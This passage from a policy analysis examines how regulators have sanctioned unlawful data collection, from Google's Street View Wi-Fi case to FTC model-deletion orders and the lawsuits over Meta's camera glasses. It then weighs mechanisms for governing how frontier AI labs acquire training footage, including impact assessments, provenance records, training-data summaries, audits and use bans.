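Everalbum's order is the most useful for judging AI training. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* counts "characteristic movements or gestures" as biometric information, and gives a person's walk and typing pattern as examples. An order with the same definition could cover a model trained on head-camera video or keystrokes, even if nobody used the model to recognise faces. But for future face recognition, the order required consent only from the account holder who uploaded a picture, not from other people who appeared in it.

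### How the FTC checked

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also let the FTC demand further reports and records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. It didn't require a technical test or an outside audit to confirm that the models were gone. The risk of prosecution is a serious deterrent to lying, but an honest executive can still overlook a copy on an old server.

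Ring's order made an exception for models whose deletion was "technically infeasible", but the chief executive had to identify each one under oath and explain why it couldn't be deleted. The order also covered only models that Ring could reasonably identify as coming from recordings that people had reviewed and labelled. Many newer models learn from unlabelled video, so a future order that copied Ring's wording could miss them. Everalbum's definition would therefore be the better template.

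Deletion can come years after an AI company receives the data. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million user photos, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified their deletion to the FTC in April 2026 and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used those models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them survive. The settlement terms the FTC announced with OkCupid in March 2026 didn't require any deletion, and the FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

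### Why these orders fit a large general model badly

The companies in the FTC's cases mostly had narrow models built from one source of data. A general model draws on thousands of sources, and the wording "in whole or in part" would cover it even if one unlawful source supplied a tiny share of its data. If one full-time contributor's 2,000 hours of human video in GR00T 2, about 0.5% of the total, turned out to be unlawful, the same wording would require NVIDIA to destroy the entire model.

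Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that deletion is likely to be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Jotwell, his later article, *The Deletion Remedy*, also objects to calling deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", the common name for it. Disgorgement traditionally means giving up the profit from a wrong. If the model in the example were worth $1 billion and every hour of video had contributed equally, that profit would be $5 million, and deletion would cost the company 200 times as much.

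This is a good argument against automatic deletion, but a payment in proportion to the amount of data would be too lenient. A developer could treat it as the price of recording people without permission, owed only if someone noticed. The share of hours can also understate the data's value, since two thousand hours from an operating theatre might be the only reason a robot can pass surgical instruments.

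Deletion may also harm others instead of the company that did wrong. By the time a regulator acts, customers may have built products on the model, and other developers may have trained on its output. If the developer released the weights, deleting its own copy changes very little.

As a middle course, a regulator could order the developer to go back to a version saved before the unlawful data went in, or to retrain without that data by a fixed date and then withdraw the old model. In the meantime, it could require filters that an outside expert has tested. Immediate deletion would often still be right for a model that people use to record or identify strangers, because every day of use adds to the harm.

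All of these options depend on knowing which data went into which model. A developer should keep a record for every training run that lists the dataset versions, the earlier model the run started from and any models whose output it used. The developer can also leave footage whose legal basis is less certain until near the end of training. If that footage is used only in the last 5% of the run and later has to be deleted, the developer can return to the version saved just before that part and repeat only that part without the footage. But models tend to memorise data from the end of training most, so the developer needs to test especially carefully for memorisation of this footage.

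The developer can also give its own team the withdrawal test suggested for suppliers, and ask for a list of every model trained on the clip. If the team can't produce that list within a day or two, the developer isn't ready to promise contributors or regulators that it can delete a contributor's data.

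## What enforcement has achieved

Regulators responded to Google's Wi-Fi collection mostly with fines, settlements and written promises. Privacy International counts at least nine countries outside the United States that found Google had broken the law. None of them fined it more than €300,000 for the collection.

### What the Wi-Fi collection cost Google

Most of the European figures in the table come from Ward and Van den Bulck, two lawyers who compared the cases in 2013. The delays are counted from May 2010, when Google stopped collecting, so they exclude the years when the cars were recording. The last column shows how long Google took to earn each sum in profit. Burt (2012) reports in *Google Fined $25,000 for Impeding FCC Street View Probe* that the company made $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2012, which is about $26,000 a minute.

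| Authority | Date and delay | Finding | Sanction | Legal maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (ICO) | November 2010, 6 months | Significant breach | Undertaking to delete the data, train staff and accept an audit | £500,000 | No fine |
| France (CNIL) | March 2011, 10 months | Serious violations | €100,000 | €150,000 for a first breach | 5 minutes |
| Belgium (prosecutor) | August 2011, 15 months | None, as Google settled | €150,000 | €550,000 | 8 minutes |
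| US (FCC) | April 2012, 23 months | Google impeded the inquiry | $25,000 | Base amount of $4,000, which the FCC may raise | 1 minute |
| 38 US states and the District of Columbia | March 2013, 2 years 10 months | None, as Google settled | $7 million | Varies by state | 4.5 hours |
| Hamburg | April 2013, 2 years 11 months | Negligent, unauthorised collection | €145,000 | €150,000 for negligence | 7 minutes |
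| South Korea | January 2014, 3 years 8 months | Illegal collection | 212 million won (about $200,000) | 1% of revenue | 8 minutes |
| Spain | November 2017, 7 years 6 months | Serious violation | €300,000 | Over $3 million for all the alleged breaches | 13 minutes |

These penalties come to about $8.1 million, or a little over five hours of profit.

Ward and Van den Bulck count 39 American states. The appeals judge Bade (2021) counts 38 states plus the District of Columbia in *In re Google Inc. Street View Electronic Communications Litigation*, so the 39 probably includes the District. The Korean maximum is also uncertain. Telecompaper's *KCC slaps KRW 212 mln fine on Google* describes the fine as 10% above a legal cap of 193 million won, but a regulator can't normally exceed a cap, so the 193 million won was more likely a base amount that it could raise.

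Spain took longest because its authority put the fine on hold until a judicial review ended, according to MLex's *Google fined EUR300,000 in Spain for street-view WiFi harvesting* (2017). INCIBE's *AEPD punishes Google for collecting personal data without consent* (2017) reports that the data included network names containing people's first and last names. Even the part of the Wi-Fi log that Google meant to keep could therefore identify someone.

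Some of these fines were small because the law set low limits. Hamburg fined Google 97% of the maximum for negligence, and its commissioner, Johannes Caspar, called the available sanctions "totally inadequate" (ITPro's *Hamburg fines Google for Street View data breach*). If he had found that Google acted intentionally, he could have fined it €300,000, which is Google's profit for a quarter of an hour.

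Other authorities penalised Google far less than the law allowed. *In Largest Fine, CNIL Duns Google €100,000 For WiFi Collection* (Bhatti, 2011) reported that Spain could impose a fine of more than $3 million, over eight times what it eventually imposed. The ICO could have fined Google up to £500,000, although it had held that power for only the last month of the collection. In 2010, it judged that better training and procedures would do more good than a fine too small to affect the company.

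In 2013, the ICO gave a different reason for not fining Google, which was that the harm to individuals was too slight. Its head of enforcement said the punishment would have been far worse if the data had not been contained (Wired-Gov's *Further action for Google over Wi-Fi data collection* (2013)). Under a test like this, a developer that records people unlawfully and keeps the footage to itself would seldom be fined, though it is fair to punish a leak more severely than data kept secure.

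The FCC fined Google only for obstruction, after the company delayed for months before producing emails and naming employees. David Silverman, a lawyer who analysed the decision, writes that the agency raised the base amount because Google had deliberately refused to comply and had revenues of $38 billion a year. The fine still equalled only about a minute of Google's profit, so a company might well find it cheaper to stall a regulator than to cooperate.

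### The British data that Google hadn't deleted

Under its undertaking to the ICO, Google should have deleted the British payload data in December 2010. On 27 July 2012, it told the regulator that it still had some. The ICO said this appeared to breach the undertaking and called it "cause for concern", as SCL's *Google’s Street View and the ICO* (2012) reports.

Google had found the data while manually inspecting and rescanning thousands of Street View disks, according to a letter quoted in EDRi's *Google still holds data unlawfully obtained by StreetView*. The ICO's 2011 audit of Google's privacy procedures had not uncovered it. Mark Young, a privacy lawyer, lists ten other countries whose data turned up: Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland, Austria and Australia.

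In May 2010, Google deleted its Irish data in front of an independent witness. A witness can confirm that someone wiped a particular disk, but can't rule out the existence of other disks. A regulator that orders deletion should first demand an inventory of every disk and copy, then check a sample of those that supposedly hold nothing relevant.

Google wanted to destroy the remaining British data, but the ICO asked to examine it first. Google found more disks during the inquiry. In June 2013, the ICO issued a formal notice that gave Google 35 days to delete the data and made failure to comply a contempt of court. This was a much stronger order than the 2010 undertaking, but Google paid no penalty for missing the first deadline by two and a half years.

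### Whether the collection was illegal interception

American authorities disagreed about whether recording the content sent over an open Wi-Fi network was illegal. Federal wiretap law lets anyone intercept an electronic communication that is "readily accessible to the general public". A radio communication generally meets that definition if it isn't scrambled or encrypted. If Wi-Fi traffic counts as a radio communication, anyone may record the traffic on an unencrypted network.

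The FCC accepted this reading in April 2012. It was enforcing section 705 of the Communications Act, which bans intercepting radio communications and then using or publishing them. Section 705 is subject to the wiretap law's exception, so the FCC found no violation in the collection of unencrypted data. Dark Reading's *FCC slaps Google with a $25,000 fine for obstructing its investigation* reports that the FCC also said it had no clear precedent for applying the Act to Wi-Fi and couldn't answer important factual questions without the engineer's testimony. The Justice Department had already decided in May 2011 not to prosecute Google under the wiretap law.

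The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, took the opposite view in *Joffe v. Google*, a lawsuit by people whose networks the cars had passed. Writing for three judges, Bybee (2013) held that Wi-Fi data is not a radio communication under the statute. The judges gave the term its everyday meaning, mainly broadcasts that people listen to, so the special definition didn't apply and an unencrypted network was not automatically open to everyone.

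In the first version of its opinion, the court also found that Wi-Fi traffic isn't readily accessible in the ordinary sense, because the signal travels only a short distance and few people know how to decode it. According to EPIC, the court withdrew that part after Google asked for a rehearing and kept only its ruling on radio communications. The Supreme Court refused to hear Google's appeal in June 2014 (EPIC's *Supreme Court Rejects Google's Street View Appeal* (2014)).

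The Ninth Circuit's decision only let the lawsuit continue, and the parties settled before a trial, so no American court decided whether Google had broken the law. The decision is still the better guide for AI developers because federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, have to follow it. Developers there can't assume they may record a signal just because it is unencrypted.

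### Who received the settlement money

The ruling exposed Google, in theory, to $600 billion in damages, because federal wiretap law lets a court award $10,000 to each victim and the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that there were 60 million victims. Google settled in June 2018 for $13 million, or about 22 cents per person.

The plaintiffs had trouble proving that the cars had recorded them. Google's cars had stored about 300 million frames of payload data, and the court appointed an expert to find out whether any came from the 18 people named in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs provided their email addresses and the addresses of their Wi-Fi equipment, and the expert built a searchable database and wrote software to look for matches. This took three years, and the report apparently didn't settle the question.

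Repeating that search for 60 million people was not feasible, so the settlement paid nothing to the rest of the class. The lawyers received 25% of the fund after costs. The remainder went to nine organisations, which each received at most a little over $1 million and promised to spend it on internet privacy. They included the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation, Consumer Reports and a research group at MIT. EPIC, which had campaigned against Google's collection from the start, successfully asked the court to add it to the list.

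David Lowery, a class member, objected to the settlement, arguing that people could submit claims or enter a lottery for the money. Several state attorneys general supported him. The appeals court rejected his argument in December 2021 because people would only be guessing whether the cars had recorded them. Judge Bade, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one criticising payments of this kind, which she called essentially civil fines that leave injured people uncompensated. The Supreme Court declined to review the settlement in October 2022 (SCOTUSblog's *Lowery v. Joffe*), more than 12 years after Google's disclosure.

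Her criticism is persuasive, but paying the victims would have required knowing who they were. When Facebook settled an Illinois lawsuit over face recognition for $650 million, people who filed claims received close to $400 each. They could show they belonged to the class because they had Facebook accounts. Bystanders in training footage are in much the same position as the Wi-Fi users, because they have no account and may not know that anyone recorded them.

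The litigation also delayed the destruction of the payload data. Google had promised the states in 2013 that it would destroy the data, but the court's expert needed to search it. The 2018 settlement therefore included a new requirement that Google destroy the data within 45 days of final approval.

### What larger fines have changed

The GDPR raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2026, Ireland's data protection authority fined Google €403 million over location tracking after a six-year investigation (Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026)). This is nearly 2,800 times the Hamburg fine, but only a little more than one day's profit for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at its 2025 rate.

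The Irish authority has imposed fines totalling about €4.5 billion, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each Irish fine before the company has to pay, so much of the rest may still arrive. Even a company that eventually loses will have had years to use the money.

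European regulators have found it even harder to enforce their decisions against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from pictures on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed about €96 million in penalties on it. When noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria in October 2025, it said Clearview had ignored the European authorities. Clearview has no office in the EU, so regulators have little to seize.

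Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three-day appeal hearing that began on 19 October 2026. British data protection law applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and argues that work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside the law. Privacy International replied that only governments, not their private suppliers, can claim such protection.

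Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also argued an order to delete its data could end its business. A company can ignore a fine from a country where it has no assets, but it can't sell searches of a database it has deleted. However, a regulator needs power over the company to enforce either sanction.

The Clearview case matters most to small developers and data suppliers that record Europeans from abroad. Frontier labs generally have European offices and customers, so they can't stay out of regulators' reach as Clearview has, but they can still appeal. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal ground. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 after OpenAI appealed. This was Europe's best-known penalty against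 a frontier lab over training data, so the annulment will make other regulators more cautious.

Texas has obtained far more money than 38 states and the District of Columbia together received from Google over Wi-Fi. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition on Facebook, which is 200 times the Wi-Fi total. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion over biometric data, location tracking and private browsing. The Texas biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation and sets no overall cap, so a company with millions of users in the state has good reason to settle.

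It is less clear whether the Texas cases changed what the companies did. Meta had switched off Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, before Texas sued, and Google said it had changed the policies at issue long before it settled. Facebook's earlier settlement in Illinois is more likely to have influenced Meta. The Texas payments may do more to deter other companies, especially those that measure faces or hands in first-person video.

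The FTC's case against General Motors is the closest to the sale of behavioural data for AI, and it produced no fine. The FTC accused GM of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding. GM sold the data to agencies that insurers used when setting prices. An order that the FTC finalised in January 2026 bars GM from sharing such data with those agencies for five years and requires drivers' express consent for most other collection and use. GM had already shut down the programme in 2024, after press reports about it.

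### The pending cases over Meta's glasses

Several cases now concern people who appear in recordings from Meta's camera glasses. The American class action began in March 2026 on behalf of buyers, who say that Meta advertised the glasses as private while sending recordings to human reviewers. On 31 August, the lawyers added non-buyers whom wearers had recorded. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes the lawyers' argument that even a bystander who agrees to a recording can't have consented to what Meta does with it afterwards. Meta disputes the allegations.

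Like the Wi-Fi plaintiffs, these bystanders may have difficulty because each will need some evidence that Meta has a recording of them. Theresia Crone, a German activist, told Soares that it is very hard to prove a company used someone's data to train AI. A court could help the bystanders find evidence by ordering Meta to search its archive, preferably by time and place rather than by face. In a separate suit, more than 70 people allege that Meta exposed their intimate pictures to reviewers.

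On 28 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta which images from the glasses it uses for training and whether people can have their data deleted. They also asked whether Meta had studied the risk that wearers would use the glasses for voyeurism (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). Two senators can't compel Meta to answer their letter, but any written answers could be useful evidence in the lawsuits.

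The German cases focus on sales. On 24 November, the country's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban, which makes the glasses with Meta, for not telling buyers that wearing them in public can break privacy law. The federation has also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. In August, HateAid filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. A win for the federation would lead to clearer warnings, but these would help bystanders only if wearers followed them.

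The Amsterdam case could have the most direct effect on AI training. *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, argued the case on 26 November together with the Dutch consumers' association. They want the court to halt sales of the glasses, require changes to those already sold and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) explains that the foundations rely on Dutch criminal laws against photographing and filming people without their consent. Their lawyers first wrote to Meta in late September, so a ruling by the expected date of 24 December would come within three months, faster than any sanction over the Wi-Fi data.

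If the groups win the training ban, Meta will need to sort recordings by where the wearer was, and someone outside the company will have to check that it does. In October, without waiting for a court ruling, the optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling the glasses in its Dutch and Belgian stores.

### A deterrence calculation

A company that considers only money will compare what it gains from breaking the law with the expected penalty, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. A developer that unlawfully recorded a million hours of video would have data worth $20 million at $20 an hour, which is within the range of Chinese prices for such footage. The table shows the expected cost at two probabilities, assuming a new model would cost $100 million to train.

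| Sanction | Total cost if imposed | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine the size of Hamburg's | $190,000 | $19,000 | $76,000 |
| Fine of $50 million | $50 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| The same fine, plus deletion of the data and the model | $170 million | $17 million | $68 million |

The smallest fine would not deter this developer even if it were certain to pay. A $50 million fine would offset the value of the data only if the chance of paying it were at least 40%. If the chance were 10%, the fine would have to be $200 million, the GDPR's maximum for a company with $5 billion in annual turnover. Requiring deletion as well as the $50 million fine would lower the break-even probability from 40% to about 12%, because the developer would lose the footage and have to train again.

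Delay weakens all of these sanctions. If a developer can earn 10% a year on its money, paying a fine after seven and a half years, as Google did in Spain, costs it less than half as much as paying immediately. A deletion order loses force even faster, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

Regulators can often raise the chance of a sanction more easily than the size of the fine. They could have inspectors open random clips and ask for the consent records, and they could reward annotators who report unlawful footage. If such measures raised the chance of a sanction from 10% to 20%, they would add as much deterrence as doubling every penalty.

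Carelessness by Google's managers explains the Wi-Fi case better than the calculation does. Google's cars collected payload data that had no value to the company, so even a small fine exceeded what it stood to gain. A larger potential fine might still have helped, by giving the managers a better reason to read the design document.

The valuable part of the Wi-Fi log was the list of networks and their locations, and Google kept most of it. CNIL said this collection had let Google build an extremely powerful location database and gain a dominant position in the market, and it cited Google's economic advantage among its reasons for the fine (EPIC's *France Fines Google for Street View Wi-Fi Data Collection*). If a regulator takes away only the data a company never wanted, the company keeps nearly all the benefit of the collection. An equivalent order for an AI developer would require it to delete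 the sound from its videos but let it train on the pictures.

### What halts, audits and orders changed

Orders to stop produced faster changes than most of the fines. Google lowered its cameras within eight months of the Czech refusal, without paying anything. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The block changed more for ordinary people than the later fine, which failed in court.

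Threats of penalties have also worked. Google introduced its "_nomap" option seven months after the Dutch authority threatened to fine it up to €1 million. But some changes only moved the collection elsewhere. After the scandal, Google stopped gathering Wi-Fi data with its cars, but CNIL complained that it was now collecting network locations through people's phones without their knowledge. Google replied that its phone service asked users to opt in.

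There is less evidence that audits and training programmes work. Google's settlement with American states required staff training, an annual privacy week, a YouTube video on encrypting a home network and newspaper advertisements with the same advice. Training can help an engineer recognise a problem, but the advertisements mostly made the public responsible for protecting itself from companies like Google.

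A formal order can be valuable even without a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million for violating a 2011 order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. That was more than all the Wi-Fi penalties and the $13 million class settlement combined. GM now faces a similar risk if it misuses driving data again.

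Halting data collection in one country will put less pressure on an AI developer than it did on Google. Street View without Germany had a gap that customers noticed. A developer whose contributors film in 112 countries could lose its footage of German kitchens and still train a robot that works nearly as well. A national regulator has more influence over sales of the finished product, since no other country can replace access to German customers.

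## Choosing governance mechanisms for frontier labs

A regulator that can block sales of a finished robot has power over its maker, but by then the company has already recorded people and trained a model on the footage. Acting earlier would better protect the people in the footage and could spare the company from retraining the model. Governments and companies can choose from several mechanisms, most of which were not designed for sensor data.

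### Four tests for a mechanism

The Street View disputes suggest four questions to ask about any mechanism:

- Does it act before collection? Google had to photograph Japanese streets twice because nobody had questioned the height of its cameras in time.
- Does it reach data bought from suppliers? Google drove its own cars, but a lab can buy footage that has already passed through several companies.
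- Does it protect bystanders who never learn of the recording? In a HateAid study that Soares cites, 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. A right that depends on noticing the camera would be no use to most of them.
- Can outsiders verify it? Google's privacy counsel apparently believed his own denial that the cars stored payload data. An honest assurance is worth little from someone who hasn't seen the data.

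### Why frontier labs are harder to govern

Frontier labs can buy sensor data without anyone outside the deal knowing. Memories.ai's confidentiality agreements, for example, prevent it from naming the labs it supplies. People in the footage therefore can't tell which lab to contact, and regulators can't tell which to inspect.

Frontier labs build general-purpose models, so they can use the same purchased data for many purposes. The same kitchen video could train a robot controller, a video generator and an assistant that recognises objects through camera glasses. A contributor who agreed to "robot training" has agreed to only the first. Under the GDPR, the lab would have to justify each new purpose separately, but only the lab knows what those purposes are.

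A check on purchased footage is most useful between delivery and training. A lab that finds a problem then can drop the footage and lose only what it paid for it. After training, the lab may have to repeat a run that cost far more than the footage, so it has a strong reason to contest any finding against it.

### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have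 an independent board committee oversee the work.

As Mascellino describes them, the four layers cover what a model does during training and deployment, but not how a company obtains its training data. A lab could therefore buy unlawfully recorded video and still keep every promise in the accord. The omission is notable because Google, Meta and NVIDIA all hold large collections of sensor data.

In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), former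 FCC chairman Tom Wheeler objects that companies can set the scope and scale of their own oversight. That freedom also lets any signatory add data acquisition to its January standards without waiting for the others.

American laws on frontier AI have a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted weapons, as do the labs' own safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they obtained it, though some open-source models are exempt. This is the closest any frontier AI law comes to governing data acquisition, but it requires only a description, which developers must give regulators only on request.

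### Impact assessments

Under the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One of the law's examples is large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. The controller describes what it plans to do and why, judges whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and its measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the controller must consult its data protection authority before it starts. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply, or 14 for a complex plan, and can prohibit the processing.

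An assessment like this would probably have caught the problem with Google's cameras in Japan and the Czech Republic. A regulator who read that the lenses stood higher than a garden fence could have asked for a lower mast before the first car set out. The assessment would have included the payload data only if it had been based on the full list of fields rather than the product plan.

Critics can fairly object that the company carries out its own data protection impact assessment. It can avoid consulting the regulator by underestimating the remaining risk, and the GDPR doesn't require it to publish the assessment. A legislature could fix this by requiring very large programmes to consult the regulator whatever their assessments find, such as those that record more than 100,000 hours a year in places with bystanders.

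When a lab buys existing footage, its own assessment comes after the recording. But many buyers now specify the tasks and camera angles they want, and a lab that does this can complete its assessment before recording begins.

### Registration and permits

A permit system requires the collector to get approval before it records, whereas registration only requires it to declare what it is doing. Permits can be effective. When the Czech authority refused Google in 2010, Google lowered its cameras to get the decision reversed. China requires a licence for mapping, including surveying with a car's sensors, though mainly for national security reasons.

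The EU directive that preceded the GDPR required companies to notify regulators of much of their data processing. EU lawmakers abolished that general duty because it created a lot of paperwork and did not always improve protection. Requiring a permit for every head camera would repeat that mistake. Permits also let a government favour local companies or demand a copy of the recordings.

Registration limited to large programmes avoids most of these problems. Each entry could list the collector, countries, devices and expected hours, and the collector could name its buyers to the regulator in confidence. The regulator would then know which labs to inspect, which would overcome the main obstacle that confidentiality agreements create.

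California already requires data brokers to register. It defines them as businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. This might include a supplier whose footage shows recognisable bystanders, even if it doesn't sell names or addresses. A footage supplier that sells to Californian labs should get legal advice on whether it must register.

### Supplier checks and provenance records

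Due diligence means investigating a supplier before relying on what it sells. For footage, the main tool is a provenance record, which shows who recorded each clip, when and under what terms, and which companies have handled it since.

Governments already impose similar duties on buyers of some physical goods. Since 2021, EU companies that import more than a certain amount of tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold have had to check whether their purchases finance armed conflict. No law sets out an equivalent procedure for training footage, although a lab subject to the GDPR must be able to show a legal basis for its own use of the footage.

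A serious check would have revealed that Shoba Kirubakaran, at the factory in Karur, didn't know her recordings would train robots. It could also have stopped Clarifai from taking nearly three million photos from OkCupid, because Clarifai could have compared the transfer with OkCupid's privacy policy.

Opponents of detailed disclosure say that developers often can't get the information it requires. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes this objection to a bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. The objection is strong for text and pictures scraped from millions of websites, because nobody recorded who owned each one, but much weaker for commissioned video. The supplier paid someone for each clip, so it should know whom it paid and when.

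A supplier can falsify records. Some cameras can cryptographically sign a picture when they take it, which makes later changes to the file or its date detectable. But a signature can't show that the seamstress was free to refuse, so the buyer still needs to interview people. Provenance records also contain very little about bystanders, who signed nothing. If contributors noted the type of place and how they warned people there, the buyer could at least see which clips need closer inspection.

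Shao reports that Memories.ai's software attaches descriptions to specific moments in a video, so developers can search for an action without watching hours of footage. This could make these checks faster. A buyer could ask the supplier to search the same way for children, bathrooms and medical equipment before delivery.

### Public training data summaries

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, and the Commission intends it to help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

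The Commission's template is weakest on data such as footage bought from a broker. To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires only limited disclosure of data licensed from rightsholders. Developers must list other private third-party datasets only if these are publicly known, and can otherwise describe them in general terms. They report the total amount of each type of data by choosing one of three very broad ranges.

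The Commission justifies the light treatment of licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. This makes sense for copyright, since a film studio knows what it has licensed. But the customer in the background of a barista's video isn't a party to any such agreement, and she needs the information most.

Few developers complied early with the duty to publish a summary of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. But the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The study therefore shows that large developers were slow to publish, but it doesn't cover what they have done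 since enforcement began.

California's AB 2013 is more demanding on paper. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the subjects developers must cover, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and when it was collected. A developer that answered fully would tell the public about a purchase from a broker. In practice, OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data obtained through partnerships, which doesn't help a bystander.

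AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law. xAI is also challenging AB 2013 as unconstitutional, arguing that the law compels the company to speak and that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. California told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

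xAI has a point about competitors. If a lab discloses that it bought 50,000 hours of surgical video from a particular hospital group, its rivals will know what it is building and whom to call. But that is an argument for giving suppliers' names to a regulator in confidence, rather than for hiding everything. A public summary could still state how many hours the lab bought, in which countries, and whether the footage shows people who hadn't agreed to appear.

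A better summary would have revealed some of the reuse described earlier, such as Everalbum's training of face recognition on customers' photos, but not Google's payload data, because the people writing it would not have known the data existed. AB 2013 covers only generative AI and the EU duty covers only general-purpose models, so a controller that just moves a robot's arms could fall outside both.

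### Independent audits

An auditor can find things that a company doesn't know or would rather not disclose, if the auditor looks in the right place. The British audit of Google's privacy procedures missed payload data that was still on old disks, while the Canadian experts searched the data itself and found passwords and medical details. An audit of a lab's policy on data purchases could miss problems in the same way, so an auditor should instead choose clips from the training set and trace them back to the people who recorded them.

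California will soon have a state-recognised framework for AI audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that, with two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, California joins Connecticut and Virginia in providing for independent verification organisations. These organisations may examine how a lab obtained its data, depending on the scope of the work they are asked to do.

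Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a related problem with the White House accord, which doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells such assessments, so she benefits if companies have to use accredited auditors, but the example is realistic because a lab can get a clean report on its data by choosing which datasets the auditor sees.

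A regulator could prevent that by selecting the datasets at random and approving the auditor. Labs will object that an audit exposes valuable data, and bystanders might object to another stranger watching them. Both concerns are reasonable, but the Canadian method of searching automatically on the company's own premises largely addresses them.

### Bans on particular uses

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. European regulators had already found the database of Clearview, the obvious target, unlawful under the GDPR, but each had to assess its legal grounds for using the data and whether it had respected people's rights. Under the ban, they need to prove only what the company built and how.

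The ban wouldn't apply to most robot training. Footage from a head camera comes from neither the internet nor CCTV, and a dataset for teaching a robot to fold shirts is not a face recognition database. Bans are narrow, so they are easy to apply but also easy to design around. They can also block good uses, since a robot that helps an older person bathe has to learn what a bathroom looks like.

Two further bans would hinder developers very little. One would forbid using face or voice recognition to identify or track bystanders in training footage. The EDPB warned in October that combining such recognition with smart glasses poses a high risk to people's rights in public spaces, and robot developers seldom need to identify anyone. The other would forbid training on recordings from bathrooms, changing rooms and hospital wards unless everyone in them had agreed. The developer of the bathing robot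 could still film volunteers or actors.

### Collective opt-outs and data trusts

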